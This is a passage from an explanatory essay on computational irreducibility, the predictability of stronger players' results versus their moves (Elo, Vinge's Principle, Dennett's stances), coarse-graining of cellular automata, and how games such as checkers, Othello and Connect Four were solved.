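row 5    1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

The centre cell of row 2 has three black cells above it, so both conditions hold and it is white. The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the rest looks like a series of coin tosses. Over the first billion rows, Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones. The overall proportion is therefore easy to guess, but nobody knows a quick way to work out the colour of a particular cell. The direct method takes about n² cell updates to find the centre cell of row n.

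A very similar rule, Rule 150, does have a shortcut. It makes a cell black when an odd number of the three cells above it are black. Its centre column is entirely black, and the column beside it follows a simple formula. Number the starting row 1, write the row number in binary, and count the zeros at the end. The cell is black if the count is odd and white if it is even. One million in binary ends in six zeros, so the cell in row 1,000,000 is white. The formula needs only the 20 binary digits of the row number, so nobody has to compute the 999,999 rows above it.

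Wolfram suspects that Rule 30 has no comparable shortcut, which would make it computationally irreducible, a term he introduced. His evidence is that many attempts to find one have failed. He applied a wide range of statistical tests to the centre column and found no significant departure from randomness, and he tried without success to train a neural network to compute the column.

### Are the Rule 30 prizes still open?

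In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat for good, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes work at least proportional to n. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page from a private project on these problems, listed all three as open in October 2026.

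Mathematicians have made some progress on the first question. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic, but her result leaves open whether one column can. Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column ever settles on a single colour, whatever finite pattern of black cells the run starts from. If the starting pattern extends no more than w cells to either side of the centre, the centre can keep its initial colour for at most w + 2 rows. It is still unknown whether the column can eventually alternate between two colours, which is the next simplest possibility.

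*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some simple shortcuts. The formula for Rule 150 can run on a machine with four states that reads the binary digits of the row number from the right. Any machine of this type that produces the whole centre column of Rule 30 would need at least 8,191 states. A larger machine, or a different kind of program, might still provide a shortcut.

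A billion cells that look random do not answer any of these questions. Wolfram found a four-colour rule whose centre column looks random for 251 steps, then stays at one value for at least the next million steps. Rule 30 must eventually repeat if it runs on a ring of n cells, because the ring has only 2ⁿ states. In the cases Wolfram plotted, the cycle was about 2 to the power 0.63n steps long. If that trend continued, a ring of 300 cells would take nearly 10⁵⁷ steps to complete a cycle.

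### What counts as a shortcut

Zwirn and Delahaye point out that one natural definition of computational irreducibility is too strict. It requires that the nth state be reachable only by passing through all the earlier ones. A program could, for example, compute every Rule 30 row with black and white exchanged, then swap the colours back in the last row. It would get the right answer without computing any of the true rows in between, but it would do just as much work, so it should not stop Rule 30 from counting as irreducible.

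The digits of pi show that a method can skip the earlier results without being especially fast. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that finding the nth digit required computing all the previous ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to find the nth binary digit without them. According to Wolfram, the work still grows at least in proportion to n because the calculation needs high precision.

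A definition based only on speed has its own difficulties. The fastest program for any single outcome simply prints the answer, so irreducibility has to concern a whole series of outcomes. Speed also depends on the type of machine. Zwirn and Delahaye note that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, needs about l² steps to check whether a string of length l is a palindrome if it has one memory tape, but only about l steps if it has two. Because a suitably redesigned machine can make most computations faster by a fixed factor, such as ten or a hundred, a true shortcut must make the work grow more slowly as n increases.

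Zwirn and Delahaye's formal definition combines the two ideas. In Krumm and Müller's summary (*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, 2021), a function f is irreducible if every efficient Turing machine that computes f(n) essentially has to compute f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n−1) as well. "Essentially" allows for disguised versions of the earlier values, such as the negatives of the Rule 30 rows. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if a process is irreducible in this sense, no method can compute its nth state faster than simulating it. But Krumm and Müller observe that the definition involves many choices of detail, and that it is unclear how many functions satisfy it.

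### What the time hierarchy theorem establishes

Mathematicians can prove that some computations have no fast method. The time hierarchy theorem states that computers given sufficiently more time can solve problems that no program can solve in the original time. For example, Zwirn and Delahaye describe problems that a two-tape machine can solve in about n² log² n steps but not in about n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

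The proof is Turing's argument with a time limit. A program C receives the text of another program p and runs p on that text for a limited number of steps. If p answers yes within the limit, C answers no, and otherwise C answers yes. C takes longer than the limit because it must carry out p's steps and keep count of them. No program q that always finishes within the limit can agree with C on every input, because C gives the opposite of q's answer when both receive q's text. The full proof adds padding to the text so that the limit is long enough for the simulation.

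The theorem rules out a universal accelerator, a method that could get any program's results much sooner. It also supports proofs that certain problems are hard, including finding the winner in chess positions on boards of every size. But C's problem was invented to be hard, and the theorem doesn't show whether Rule 30, the 3n+1 rule or any other process that already interests us is equally hard. It also doesn't rule out a faster program that is right in most cases but fails in some.

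Someone could prove that Rule 30 has a shortcut by producing one, but to prove that it has none, they would have to rule out every possible program, including those based on undiscovered mathematics. Shortcuts can also be hard to see, as with computing 3¹⁰⁰⁰, which seems to require 999 multiplications but takes only 14 with repeated squaring. This works because we can group multiplications in any order, but nobody knows a similar way to regroup the steps of Rule 30. Wolfram says that almost all known explicit lower limits on computation time are little more than the time needed to read the input. Irreducibility is therefore still a conjecture for Rule 30 and most other particular systems.

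Even if the conjecture is true, someone could still predict Rule 30's millionth cell by running the rule on a computer faster than the one being predicted. The difficulty also differs from chaos, where prediction fails because the starting state is not known exactly, since Rule 30 starts from a single black cell.

### Free choice without shortcuts

Several writers have used the lack of shortcuts to explain why people feel that their choices are free. Wolfram suggested that although the parts of the brain follow definite laws, their overall behaviour is probably irreducible, and that this is why the will appears free. On this account, nobody can quickly calculate what a person will decide, not even that person.

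The physicist Seth Lloyd gave the idea a more mathematical form. He treated people as "deciders", programs that receive the description of a problem and answer yes or no, or never reach a decision. According to Krumm and Müller, he adapted the halting argument to show that no procedure can predict every decider's answer to every problem. If each decider has a time limit, a procedure can predict every decision, but some predictions must take longer than the limit. Lloyd concluded that a decider cannot, in general, know what it will decide without going through a process at least as involved as making the decision.

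Lloyd's proof concerns general methods and the hardest cases. It doesn't show that any particular choice, such as what to have for breakfast, is hard to predict, and he accepted that some deciders are always predictable. An explanation of how choice feels based on this proof must also account for the many decisions that people foresee easily. Someone who has ordered the same coffee every morning for years knows what she will order tomorrow, but she doesn't usually feel forced to order it.

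The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected to Wolfram's account on the grounds that a will may appear free without being free. Rummens and Cuypers separate freedom from unpredictability. A simple machine that defies forecasts is unpredictable to anyone who has to show it the forecast, but that doesn't make it free. And if somebody correctly predicts that you will help your neighbour mend a shed, because you see no good reason to refuse, your help seems no less free. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, also rejects attempts to use that paradox to support compatibilism, the view that free will is possible in a deterministic world.

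Krumm and Müller agree that freedom does not depend on prediction being slow. They imagine a cook, John Smith, who on some mornings remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan John and his apartment the night before and lock a computer in a safe to simulate what he will do. A fast computer gives the right answer half an hour before breakfast, while a slow one gives the same answer after breakfast. Krumm and Müller argue that John must be equally free in both cases.

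Krumm and Müller think it matters whether the computer had to reproduce John's memories and feelings to get the answer. If it could predict the omelette by some unrelated method, John might reasonably doubt that his thoughts were the source of his choice. He has better grounds for calling the choice his own if every successful prediction must include something that corresponds to those thoughts. Krumm and Müller call this property computational sourcehood, and they conjecture that most computations have it. The universal machines in standard textbooks, which can imitate any other machine, work by copying the other machine's steps one at a time. Krumm and Müller have not proved that every universal machine must work this way for most of the programs it imitates, and they are still looking for the right precise statement of the conjecture.

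## The view that results can be foreseen when the steps cannot

The arguments about Rule 30 and about machines that defy forecasts concern exact outcomes, such as the colour of one cell or the state of one lamp. People often want to know something less detailed. Someone watching a chess champion play a beginner can be nearly sure who will win without predicting a single move. On this view, an observer can have good reason to expect a result while having little idea of the steps that will lead to it.

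### A stronger player's moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, developed the view in a series of essays in 2008. Suppose you are a weak chess player facing Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If you could predict his move in every position, you could play as well as he does by making those moves yourself. You can't play that well, so you can't predict all his moves, but you can still be confident that he will beat you.

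In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that a chess player is better if the belief doesn't help you guess his moves. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player guessing either man's next move can only pick the best move he can see, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only his forecast of the result, and he gives more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. That forecast can turn out wrong, so the belief is testable.

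Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but you can predict where it will end up. You don't even need to know where the journey starts, only that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there and knows the city. An ordinary shortcut differs because it also gives the intermediate steps. If a coin shows heads and somebody turns it over every minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes because 100 is even, and the same rule gives its face after 37 minutes.

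The forecast works because your friend chooses each turn to reach the destination. If a road is closed, your friend takes another, so many different routes end in the same place. This kind of correction doesn't require intelligence. A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on whenever the room gets colder than that, so you can forecast the evening's temperature without knowing when anyone will open a window or when the boiler will fire.

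### Ratings and bits

Chess players' Elo ratings put a number on this confidence. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the formula is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a 400-point lead, this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games, the favourite might win 91 and lose 9, or win 82 and draw 18. An 800-point lead gives 0.99. TechSpot puts the chess program Stockfish at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the highest rating of Magnus Carlsen, although the comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs.

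The next move is much less certain than the result. If a position has 35 legal moves and you treat them as equally likely, your uncertainty is log₂ 35, or about 5.1 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Over 40 such moves by one player, that adds up to about 205 bits. If we ignore draws, the result of a game that one player has a 0.91 probability of winning has only about 0.44 bits of uncertainty. Even a weak player can predict moves better than this even guess, because many legal moves are plainly bad and some positions leave only one sensible reply, but the gap remains very large.

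The formula contains nothing about chess. A rating summarises past results, so the forecast depends on the next game being similar to the earlier ones.

### Calibrated but not random

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 10 per cent happen about 10 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The Elo forecast is calibrated if favourites with a 400-point lead collect about 91 per cent of the points. Giving each of 35 moves an equal chance is automatically calibrated, since exactly one of them is played each turn. A forecaster can therefore be calibrated without knowing anything about which move will be played. The Elo forecast of the result is more useful because it can be calibrated and still strongly favour one side.

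A player whose moves you can't predict isn't necessarily moving at random. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, explains the difference with an imaginary opponent. Suppose you assign a probability to each move that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, might make next. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

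Surprising moves also call for different reactions. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, its search has probably found something you missed, which is a reason to be more confident that you will lose. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably picked a bad move by chance.

The game of 21 stones shows how large the difference can be. A spectator who doesn't know the rule of four would give each of the first player's options a probability of one third. An expert first player wins every game. A first player who chooses at random wins only one game in 3⁶, or 729, because winning requires finding the one winning move on each of six turns against an opponent who knows the rule and takes one stone whenever he faces a multiple of 4.

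The spectator's two forecasts contradict each other. He confidently expects the expert to win, but if he multiplied his one-third guesses along every possible game, he would get the same 1 in 729 chance for the expert. He can hold both forecasts only because he hasn't done the multiplication. If he did, he should change his guesses about the moves, since the expert's record is better evidence. The same is true of Deep Blue, except that nobody can multiply probabilities along every possible game of chess. The rules fix all the consequences, but, as Turing pointed out, a person who knows the rules does not immediately know what follows from them.

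Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a companion page to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI. They describe a stronger player as knowing more about the games the rules allow. A surprising move from such a player is therefore evidence about the game as well as the player.

### Vinge's Principle

The idea that we cannot predict the exact choices of a cleverer mind is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

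Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work, states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The restriction to such domains is necessary because anyone who knows the rule of four can name every winning move in the stone game, however intelligent the opponent.

Even in chess, the argument rules out only the ability to predict every move. A beginner can predict a champion's reply when the rules allow just one. Being hard to predict also does not show that a player is strong, since Kasparov might struggle to guess which mistake a beginner will make next.

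A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. This is correct in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would need more than six years to follow one second of its search. A second copy of the machine could predict the moves in practice. Arbital's wording allows for this, since it says that the designers give up the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". Vinge's Principle is best understood as a claim about predictors who rely on their own skill at the game, and it doesn't imply that the moves are unpredictable to everyone.

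As Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible continuations, which justified their belief that it would try to win and would do so effectively. They could therefore decide to run it without knowing what it would play or how Kasparov would reply. But they had no proof that it would win, and an earlier version had lost a match to him in 1996.

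### Predicting from goals and beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), had already used a chess computer to explain how goals help us predict behaviour. He described three ways to forecast its next move. From the physical stance, a forecaster traces the electrical events through the machine, which would work in principle but be absurdly laborious. From the design stance, the forecaster follows the program and assumes nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, the forecaster works out the most rational move given the computer's goals and information.

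Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope of predicting the machine's moves was to treat it like an intelligent human player. In the same way, we expect a mouse that sees cheese at one hole and a cat at another to go for the cheese, without knowing anything about its nerves. Dennett added that the forecast is the same whether we describe the computer as having beliefs and desires or stored information and goals.

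Dennett was trying to predict the moves themselves, which Yudkowsky says a weaker player cannot do reliably. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious" because the goals and information may not favour any one move, the program may have flaws, or the forecaster may be worse than the computer at finding the best move. The last problem grows as the computer improves. A strong player could often anticipate the moves of the programs of 1971, but using the same method against Stockfish, they would mostly predict the inferior moves they would choose themselves. They could, however, more safely predict that Stockfish will win.

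Explanations based on goals can also be too flexible. Dennett observes that when a prediction based on someone's goals fails, we usually adjust our view of what the person knew or wanted before we question their rationality. With enough adjustments, we could explain almost any move afterwards. The result therefore counts as evidence only if the forecaster stated the goal and the expected result in advance.

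### Coarse descriptions of cellular automata

A system with no goals can also be easier to foresee in outline than in detail. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tested this on the 256 elementary cellular automata, the two-colour rules of the same form as Rule 30. They looked for ways to coarse-grain each rule, which means replacing it with a rule that keeps track of less information. Their method has three steps:

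1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Give each possible block a label, using the same label for at least two different blocks so that some information is lost.
3. Run the original rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks. If the three starting labels always determine the middle block's new label, the labels follow a cellular automaton of their own, and one of its steps covers N of the original's. If not, try other labels or another block size.

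Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. One was Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. It makes a cell black if the three cells above it are all black, or if the only black one is at the left or right end. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and labelled a block black only when all its cells were black. The labels then follow Rule 128, which makes a cell black only if all three cells above it are black.

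This works because Rule 146 can produce three black cells in a row only from five adjacent black cells directly above them. Every solid black stretch therefore loses one cell from each end at each step, and no new stretch of three or more can form. If the longest black stretch in the starting row is 11 cells, no three neighbouring cells will all be black from the fifth step onwards. This forecast takes only a moment to work out and covers the rest of an endless run, but it doesn't give the colour of any particular cell.

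The longer paper *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) also treats Rule 184 as a model of single-lane traffic. A black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. The paper groups the cells in pairs and records only the number of cars in each pair. The coarse rule follows the jams and open stretches without tracking individual cars.

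A coarse-grained rule is not always predictable, however, because it may be as complicated as the original. The most important case is Rule 110, which can carry out any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore counted it as irreducible, and it was the only elementary rule they knew to be proven so. When they grouped its cells into blocks of six, they could reduce the 64 possible blocks only to 63 labels, which hardly simplifies the rule. They also found a coarse version that is completely predictable, but it shows only that the pattern white, black, white, black, white never appears after the starting row. This establishes that a rule they class as irreducible can have a predictable feature, but not that any elementary rule proven irreducible has an interesting one.

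The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror-image or colour-swapped versions. They suspected they lacked the computing power to try large enough blocks, and argued that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description at some scale. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for two-colour coarse versions with blocks of up to seven cells. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to label seven-cell blocks with two colours, so their program abandoned a partial labelling as soon as it broke the consistency condition. They found none for the same 16 rules, but nobody has a method for proving that a rule has no coarse version at any block size.

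Coarse-graining can also go too far. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) warns that merging every state into one trivially passes the consistency test, because no distinctions remain to get wrong. Similarly, "The game will end in a win, a loss or a draw" is always correct because it rules nothing out. A useful description must leave out most of the detail and still rule something out. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) builds on Dennett's later idea of a "real pattern" and looks for coarse theories that make accurate predictions from much less data than a full description contains. The Elo formula and the rule about black stretches both meet this standard, but for different reasons. The details of Rule 146 cannot affect its coarse pattern, whereas a single bad move can change who wins at chess, so the Elo forecast depends on the stronger player avoiding such moves.

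### If the goal is uncertain

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the favourite in a chess game has taken a bribe to lose, and that a player who wants to lose always does. A 400-point rating lead then gives the favourite an expected score of 0.9 × 0.91, or about 0.82. An 800-point lead gives 0.89, and no lead can raise it above 0.9. Once the player is very skilled, nearly all the remaining uncertainty about the result comes from not knowing the player's goal, and further evidence of skill does little to reduce it.

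A forecaster who doesn't know the goal may still be able to predict some of the means. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of finding a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. If it contained superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means. Similarly, if you don't know where a driver is going, you can still expect her to stop for fuel on a long journey and to avoid driving into the river. These forecasts are much weaker than predicting her destination, and they fail if her goal is unusual.

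You can correctly predict a person's goal and the result without knowing how he will get there. You may be right that your friend will reach the airport on time and still be unpleasantly surprised by his driving. If you also care about speed limits, you need to know that he does too.

### If skill does not settle the result

Evidence of skill may come from situations unlike the one being predicted. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions in which Stockfish evaluates extra pieces as an advantage even though they can never produce a win. Leela Chess Zero, another very strong program, does no better on them. A rating from ordinary games is therefore a poor guide to play in positions like these.

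A skilled player can also lose because of the starting position. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, reports playing ten games against Stockfish, which started without its queen, and losing only one. In the stone game, a perfect player who has to move from 20 stones will lose to another perfect player. The starting position matters more in these games than in the airport forecast, which would have held for almost any address in the city.

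When opponents are closely matched, better play on both sides also makes a draw more likely, so forecasting that the better player will win a single game becomes less reliable. Correspondence players may consult chess programs during their games, which can last for months. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws in many correspondence tournaments at about 98 per cent. At that rate, only one or two games in a 78-game tournament would have a winner. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that one of his wins came from a clerical error. Draws have also become more common in games played without computer help. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), 75 per cent of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than 25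 per cent of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches.

In some settings skill makes little difference, such as a coin toss, or pinball after about a dozen bounces if an estimate by the research group AI Impacts is right. Where skill has only a small effect on each game, a forecaster can still predict the result of a long series. Suppose a player has a 55 per cent chance of winning each game, there are no draws and the games don't affect one another. That player will win more than half the games in a 100-game match about 82 per cent of the time, and more than half in a 1,000-game match over 99.9 per cent of the time, although the chance of winning any single game is still only 55 per cent.

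## Is there a shorter way than playing everything out? Evidence from solved and unsolved games

Players' ratings help predict how a game between them will end, but the rules alone determine the game-theoretic value, which is the result of perfect play. In the game of 21 stones, we can find this value immediately with a short rule. Chess also has a value, but nobody knows it. Mathematicians and programmers have found the values of many games between these extremes, and their methods show how much of the play we can skip and still be certain of the result.

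### Why these games have a value

The argument covers games in which two players take turns, both see the whole position, chance plays no part, and play must eventually end. Suppose Ann chooses left, middle or right, Bob then chooses one of three replies, and the game ends. The results below are for Ann.

```
Ann's move    results Bob can choose from    value
left          loss    win     draw           loss
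middle        draw    win     draw           draw
right         win     win     loss           loss
```

Bob will choose the worst result for Ann, so she loses if she plays left or right and draws if she plays middle. She plays middle, and the value of the game is a draw. This is backward induction, the method that solved the stone game. In a longer game, we first label the finished positions, then the positions one move earlier, and so on, always assuming that the player to move picks the best result available. If the game's length is limited, we eventually label the starting position. Every such game is therefore a win for the first player, a win for the second player or a draw.

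Chess has such a limit only because of its drawing rules. Under the current laws of FIDE, the International Chess Federation, a game ends automatically when the same position has occurred five times, or when each player has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Yim (2026), in *The maximum length of a chess game under the 2023 FIDE Laws*, proved that no game can last more than 17,697 moves, counting a move by either player as one move. Captures and pawn moves divide a game into at most 118 stretches of at most 150 moves each. That would allow 17,700 moves, but at least three stretches must be a move short in any game that has all 118.

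Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that he did not use backward induction, and that the first proof by that method seems to be John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's in 1944. Zermelo defined winning and drawing positions, but he was more interested in how long a forced win can take. He argued that it never takes more moves than the game has positions, because a player who reached the same winning position twice could have played the later moves the first time. Dénes König objected in 1927 that this argument assumes the opponent always replies the same way, and László Kalmár soon repaired the proof.

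Zermelo originally asked whether the value of a position could be "determined or at least defined in a mathematically objective manner" (quoted in MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess*). Backward induction defines the value of chess exactly and gives a method for finding it, but chess has far too many positions to label each one, as the method requires.

### Three grades of solution

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) describes three grades of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone has proved its value, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. A weak solution adds a practical method for achieving that value from the starting position against any opponent. A strong solution gives the value of every position that can arise, including those that follow bad moves.

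The rule for the stone game is a strong solution, but not every strong solution contains a shortcut. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (Young, 2026) analyses a game in which two pawns move around a four-by-four grid of cards. A card turns face down when a pawn leaves it, and the first player who cannot move loses. Young's program finds a perfect move from any position in about 20 milliseconds. It searches through the possible continuations each time, which is quick because a game lasts at most 14 moves. The program showed that the first player can win 77.7 per cent of deals, but Young offers no rule for identifying the winner from the layout of the cards.

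### Proving who wins without knowing how

In the game of Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. One tries to join the left and right edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and the other tries to join the top and bottom. A full board always contains exactly one such chain, because the only way to block an opponent completely is to finish your own. Hex therefore has no draws, and one of the players must have a winning strategy. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John Nash found a proof that it is the first player:

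1. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy.
2. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy herself, reflecting the board so that the edges match.
3. If the strategy called for the cell with the ignored stone, she would already have it. She could place another stone anywhere and ignore that one instead.
4. An extra stone never harms its owner in Hex, so she would win.
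5. Both players cannot win the same game, so the second player has no winning strategy. The first player must have one.

This argument, known as strategy stealing, is short and works on a board of any size, but it doesn't identify any winning moves. Researchers have had to use computers to find winning strategies, and they have succeeded only on small boards. The argument fails for chess because an extra move can harm the player who makes it. In some positions every legal move loses, but the player would be safe if allowed to pass.

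### Games with a formula

Some games have a formula that replaces the search. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and the player who cannot move loses. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (Čížek, Balko and Schmid, 2025) cites Charles Bouton's 1901 proof of how to tell who wins. Bouton's method lists the heap sizes in binary, one under another. The player to move loses if every column contains an even number of 1s, and otherwise wins. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, with two 1s in each column, so the player to move loses. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7, the last column has three 1s, and the player to move can win by cutting the 7 to 6.

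A formula may give the winner from a game's starting position but not from later ones. In the version of Treblecross described in *A Finite Automaton Approach to Combinatorial Games* (2026), players take turns placing a token on a row of n squares. Nobody may complete three tokens in a row, and the player who cannot move loses. On an empty board, the second player wins if the last digit of n is 0, 2, 3, 6 or 9, and the first player wins otherwise. The proof shows that one player can always steer the game into positions of a special type whose winners are known. No similar rule is known for all the other positions, and the paper suggests that none of the simple kind it studies exists.

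In the game of Sprouts, players join dots with lines that may not cross. According to the Sprouts Conjecture, which nobody has proved, the first player wins exactly when dividing the number of starting dots by 6 leaves a remainder of 3, 4 or 5. Čížek and colleagues confirmed this for 42 new positions, nearly doubling the number of known results. If the conjecture is true, one division is enough to find the winner, but so far each confirmation has required a large search.

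Patterns like this can break. In Go, the value of a board is the number of points by which Black, who moves first, wins when both sides play perfectly. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) reports that the values for single-row boards with 9 to 15 intersections are 0, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 2. If the sequence 0, 1, 2, 2 kept repeating, the value for 16 intersections would be 2, but it is 1.

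It is also hard to tell from failed attempts whether a game has a formula. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, had a language model write small game-playing neural networks directly from the rules, without training them. Where the rules it built in were not enough for perfect play, a table of exceptions covered the remaining positions. Nim needed no exceptions, tic-tac-toe needed about 18 per 1,000 positions, and two chess endgames needed an entry for every position. Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim, needed 890 per 1,000, although mathematicians have known an exact formula for it since 1907. A long table may therefore show only that this method missed a formula.

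### How a proof can skip most of the game

Without a formula, the only known way to be certain is to search, but the search can skip many possibilities. Suppose we have worked out that Ann draws if she plays middle, and we next check left. Bob's first reply makes her lose, so left is worse than middle and we can ignore his other two replies. For right, the losing reply comes last, so we look at all three. In total, we examine seven of the nine results. If we had guessed that Bob's third reply to right was his best and tried it first, we would have needed only five.

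Programmers call this method alpha-beta pruning. It always gives the same value as the full search, and a bad guess about which move to try first only makes the search slower. A chess or Othello program's estimates can therefore help in a rigorous proof even though they are often wrong.

The saving is much greater in long games. To prove that a player can force a win, we need only one good move for that player in each position, but we must answer every move the opponent could make. If each side makes 4 moves and has 10 options each time, there are 100 million ways to play. The proof needs about 10,000 of these lines, the square root of the total, though finding the right ones takes more work than writing them down.

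*Los Alamos chess game 2 (after P-K3) is solved* proves that in Los Alamos chess, if White starts without a queen and opens by advancing the king's pawn, Black can force checkmate in 21 moves. Scientists programmed this version of chess, which has no bishops and a six-by-six board, in the 1950s for an early computer, MANIAC I. The proof lists a winning move for each of 267,410,115 positions. Finding it took 15 months and several centuries of processor time, spread across many processors, but a laptop can check it in about 15 minutes. The proof is too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so it establishes that Black wins without giving a short explanation of why.

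A typical machine in that project examined about 500 million positions a second. The last column below shows how long a machine at that speed would take to visit every position once in each of four better-known games.

| Game | Possible positions | Result of perfect play | Time to visit them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4,531,985,219,092 | First player wins | 2.5 hours |
| Checkers | About 5 × 10²⁰ | Draw | 32,000 years |
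| Othello | About 10²⁸ | Draw | 630 billion years |
| Chess | At most about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ | Unknown | Up to 5.5 × 10²⁹ years |

### Connect Four, checkers and Othello

In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns of six squares and try to line up four. In 1988, Victor Allis proved that the first player can win by starting in the centre column. His proof combined search with general rules about threats. Under one of these rules, the second player always drops a disc directly on top of the first player's last one. If every column has an even number of free squares on the first player's turn, this rule gives the second player every remaining square in rows 2, 4 and 6. If every line still open to the first player needs one of those squares, the second player cannot lose, and the search can stop there. The rule fails if the second player uses it from the first move, because the first player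 can complete four in the bottom row.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reported that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta worked backwards from finished games to find the value of every position with ten pieces or fewer. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* gives the size of this database as 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. Checkers starts with 24 pieces, so a search from the opening could stop as soon as captures had left ten, and look up the exact value.

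Between the opening and the database, the team used a strong program's estimates to plan the work. They provisionally treated positions with a very good or very bad score as won or lost, completed an outline of the proof, and then replaced the estimates with exact results. They also used proof-number search, which works first on the positions that seem to need the fewest further results. For example, proving a win usually takes less work against an opponent with two legal replies than against one with twenty.

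According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Schaeffer's program finished the last branches on 27 April 2007, 18 years after he began. The Kurzweil Library's *Checkers ‘solved’ after years of number crunching* (2007) reports that the work took 10¹⁴ calculations, about one for every five million positions in the game.

Takizawa solved Othello by narrowing the search in stages. He listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise when 50 of the initial 60 empty squares remain, counting mirror images and rotations once, and had the Othello program Edax estimate the result of each. He then chose 2,587 of them that would be enough to prove the game a draw if Edax's estimates were correct.

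He checked those predictions by applying the same idea to positions with 36 empty squares, which Edax could search to the end. When an exact result differed from an estimate, he added it to the record and worked out which other positions the proof now needed. Edax solved 1,505,367,525 of the 36-empty-square positions in total. He used the estimates to choose which positions to search, but the proof does not depend on any estimate being correct.

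The search covered about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, or one in every six or seven billion in the game. Much of this effort went into positions where one side already seemed to be winning easily. A player would skip these, but a proof has to include them because even a lopsided estimate can be wrong.

### Is chess next?

In September 2026 Elon Musk wrote that very few chess moves are "not utterly stupid" and that chess "will be fully solved one day". Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, agrees that usually only a few legal moves in a position are serious, and that chess programs quickly discard the rest. But he points out that "solved" has a strict mathematical meaning. A program can win the world championship by discarding moves that look bad, but solving chess requires proving that they are bad. The lopsided positions in Othello suggest that these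 proofs could be a large part of the work.

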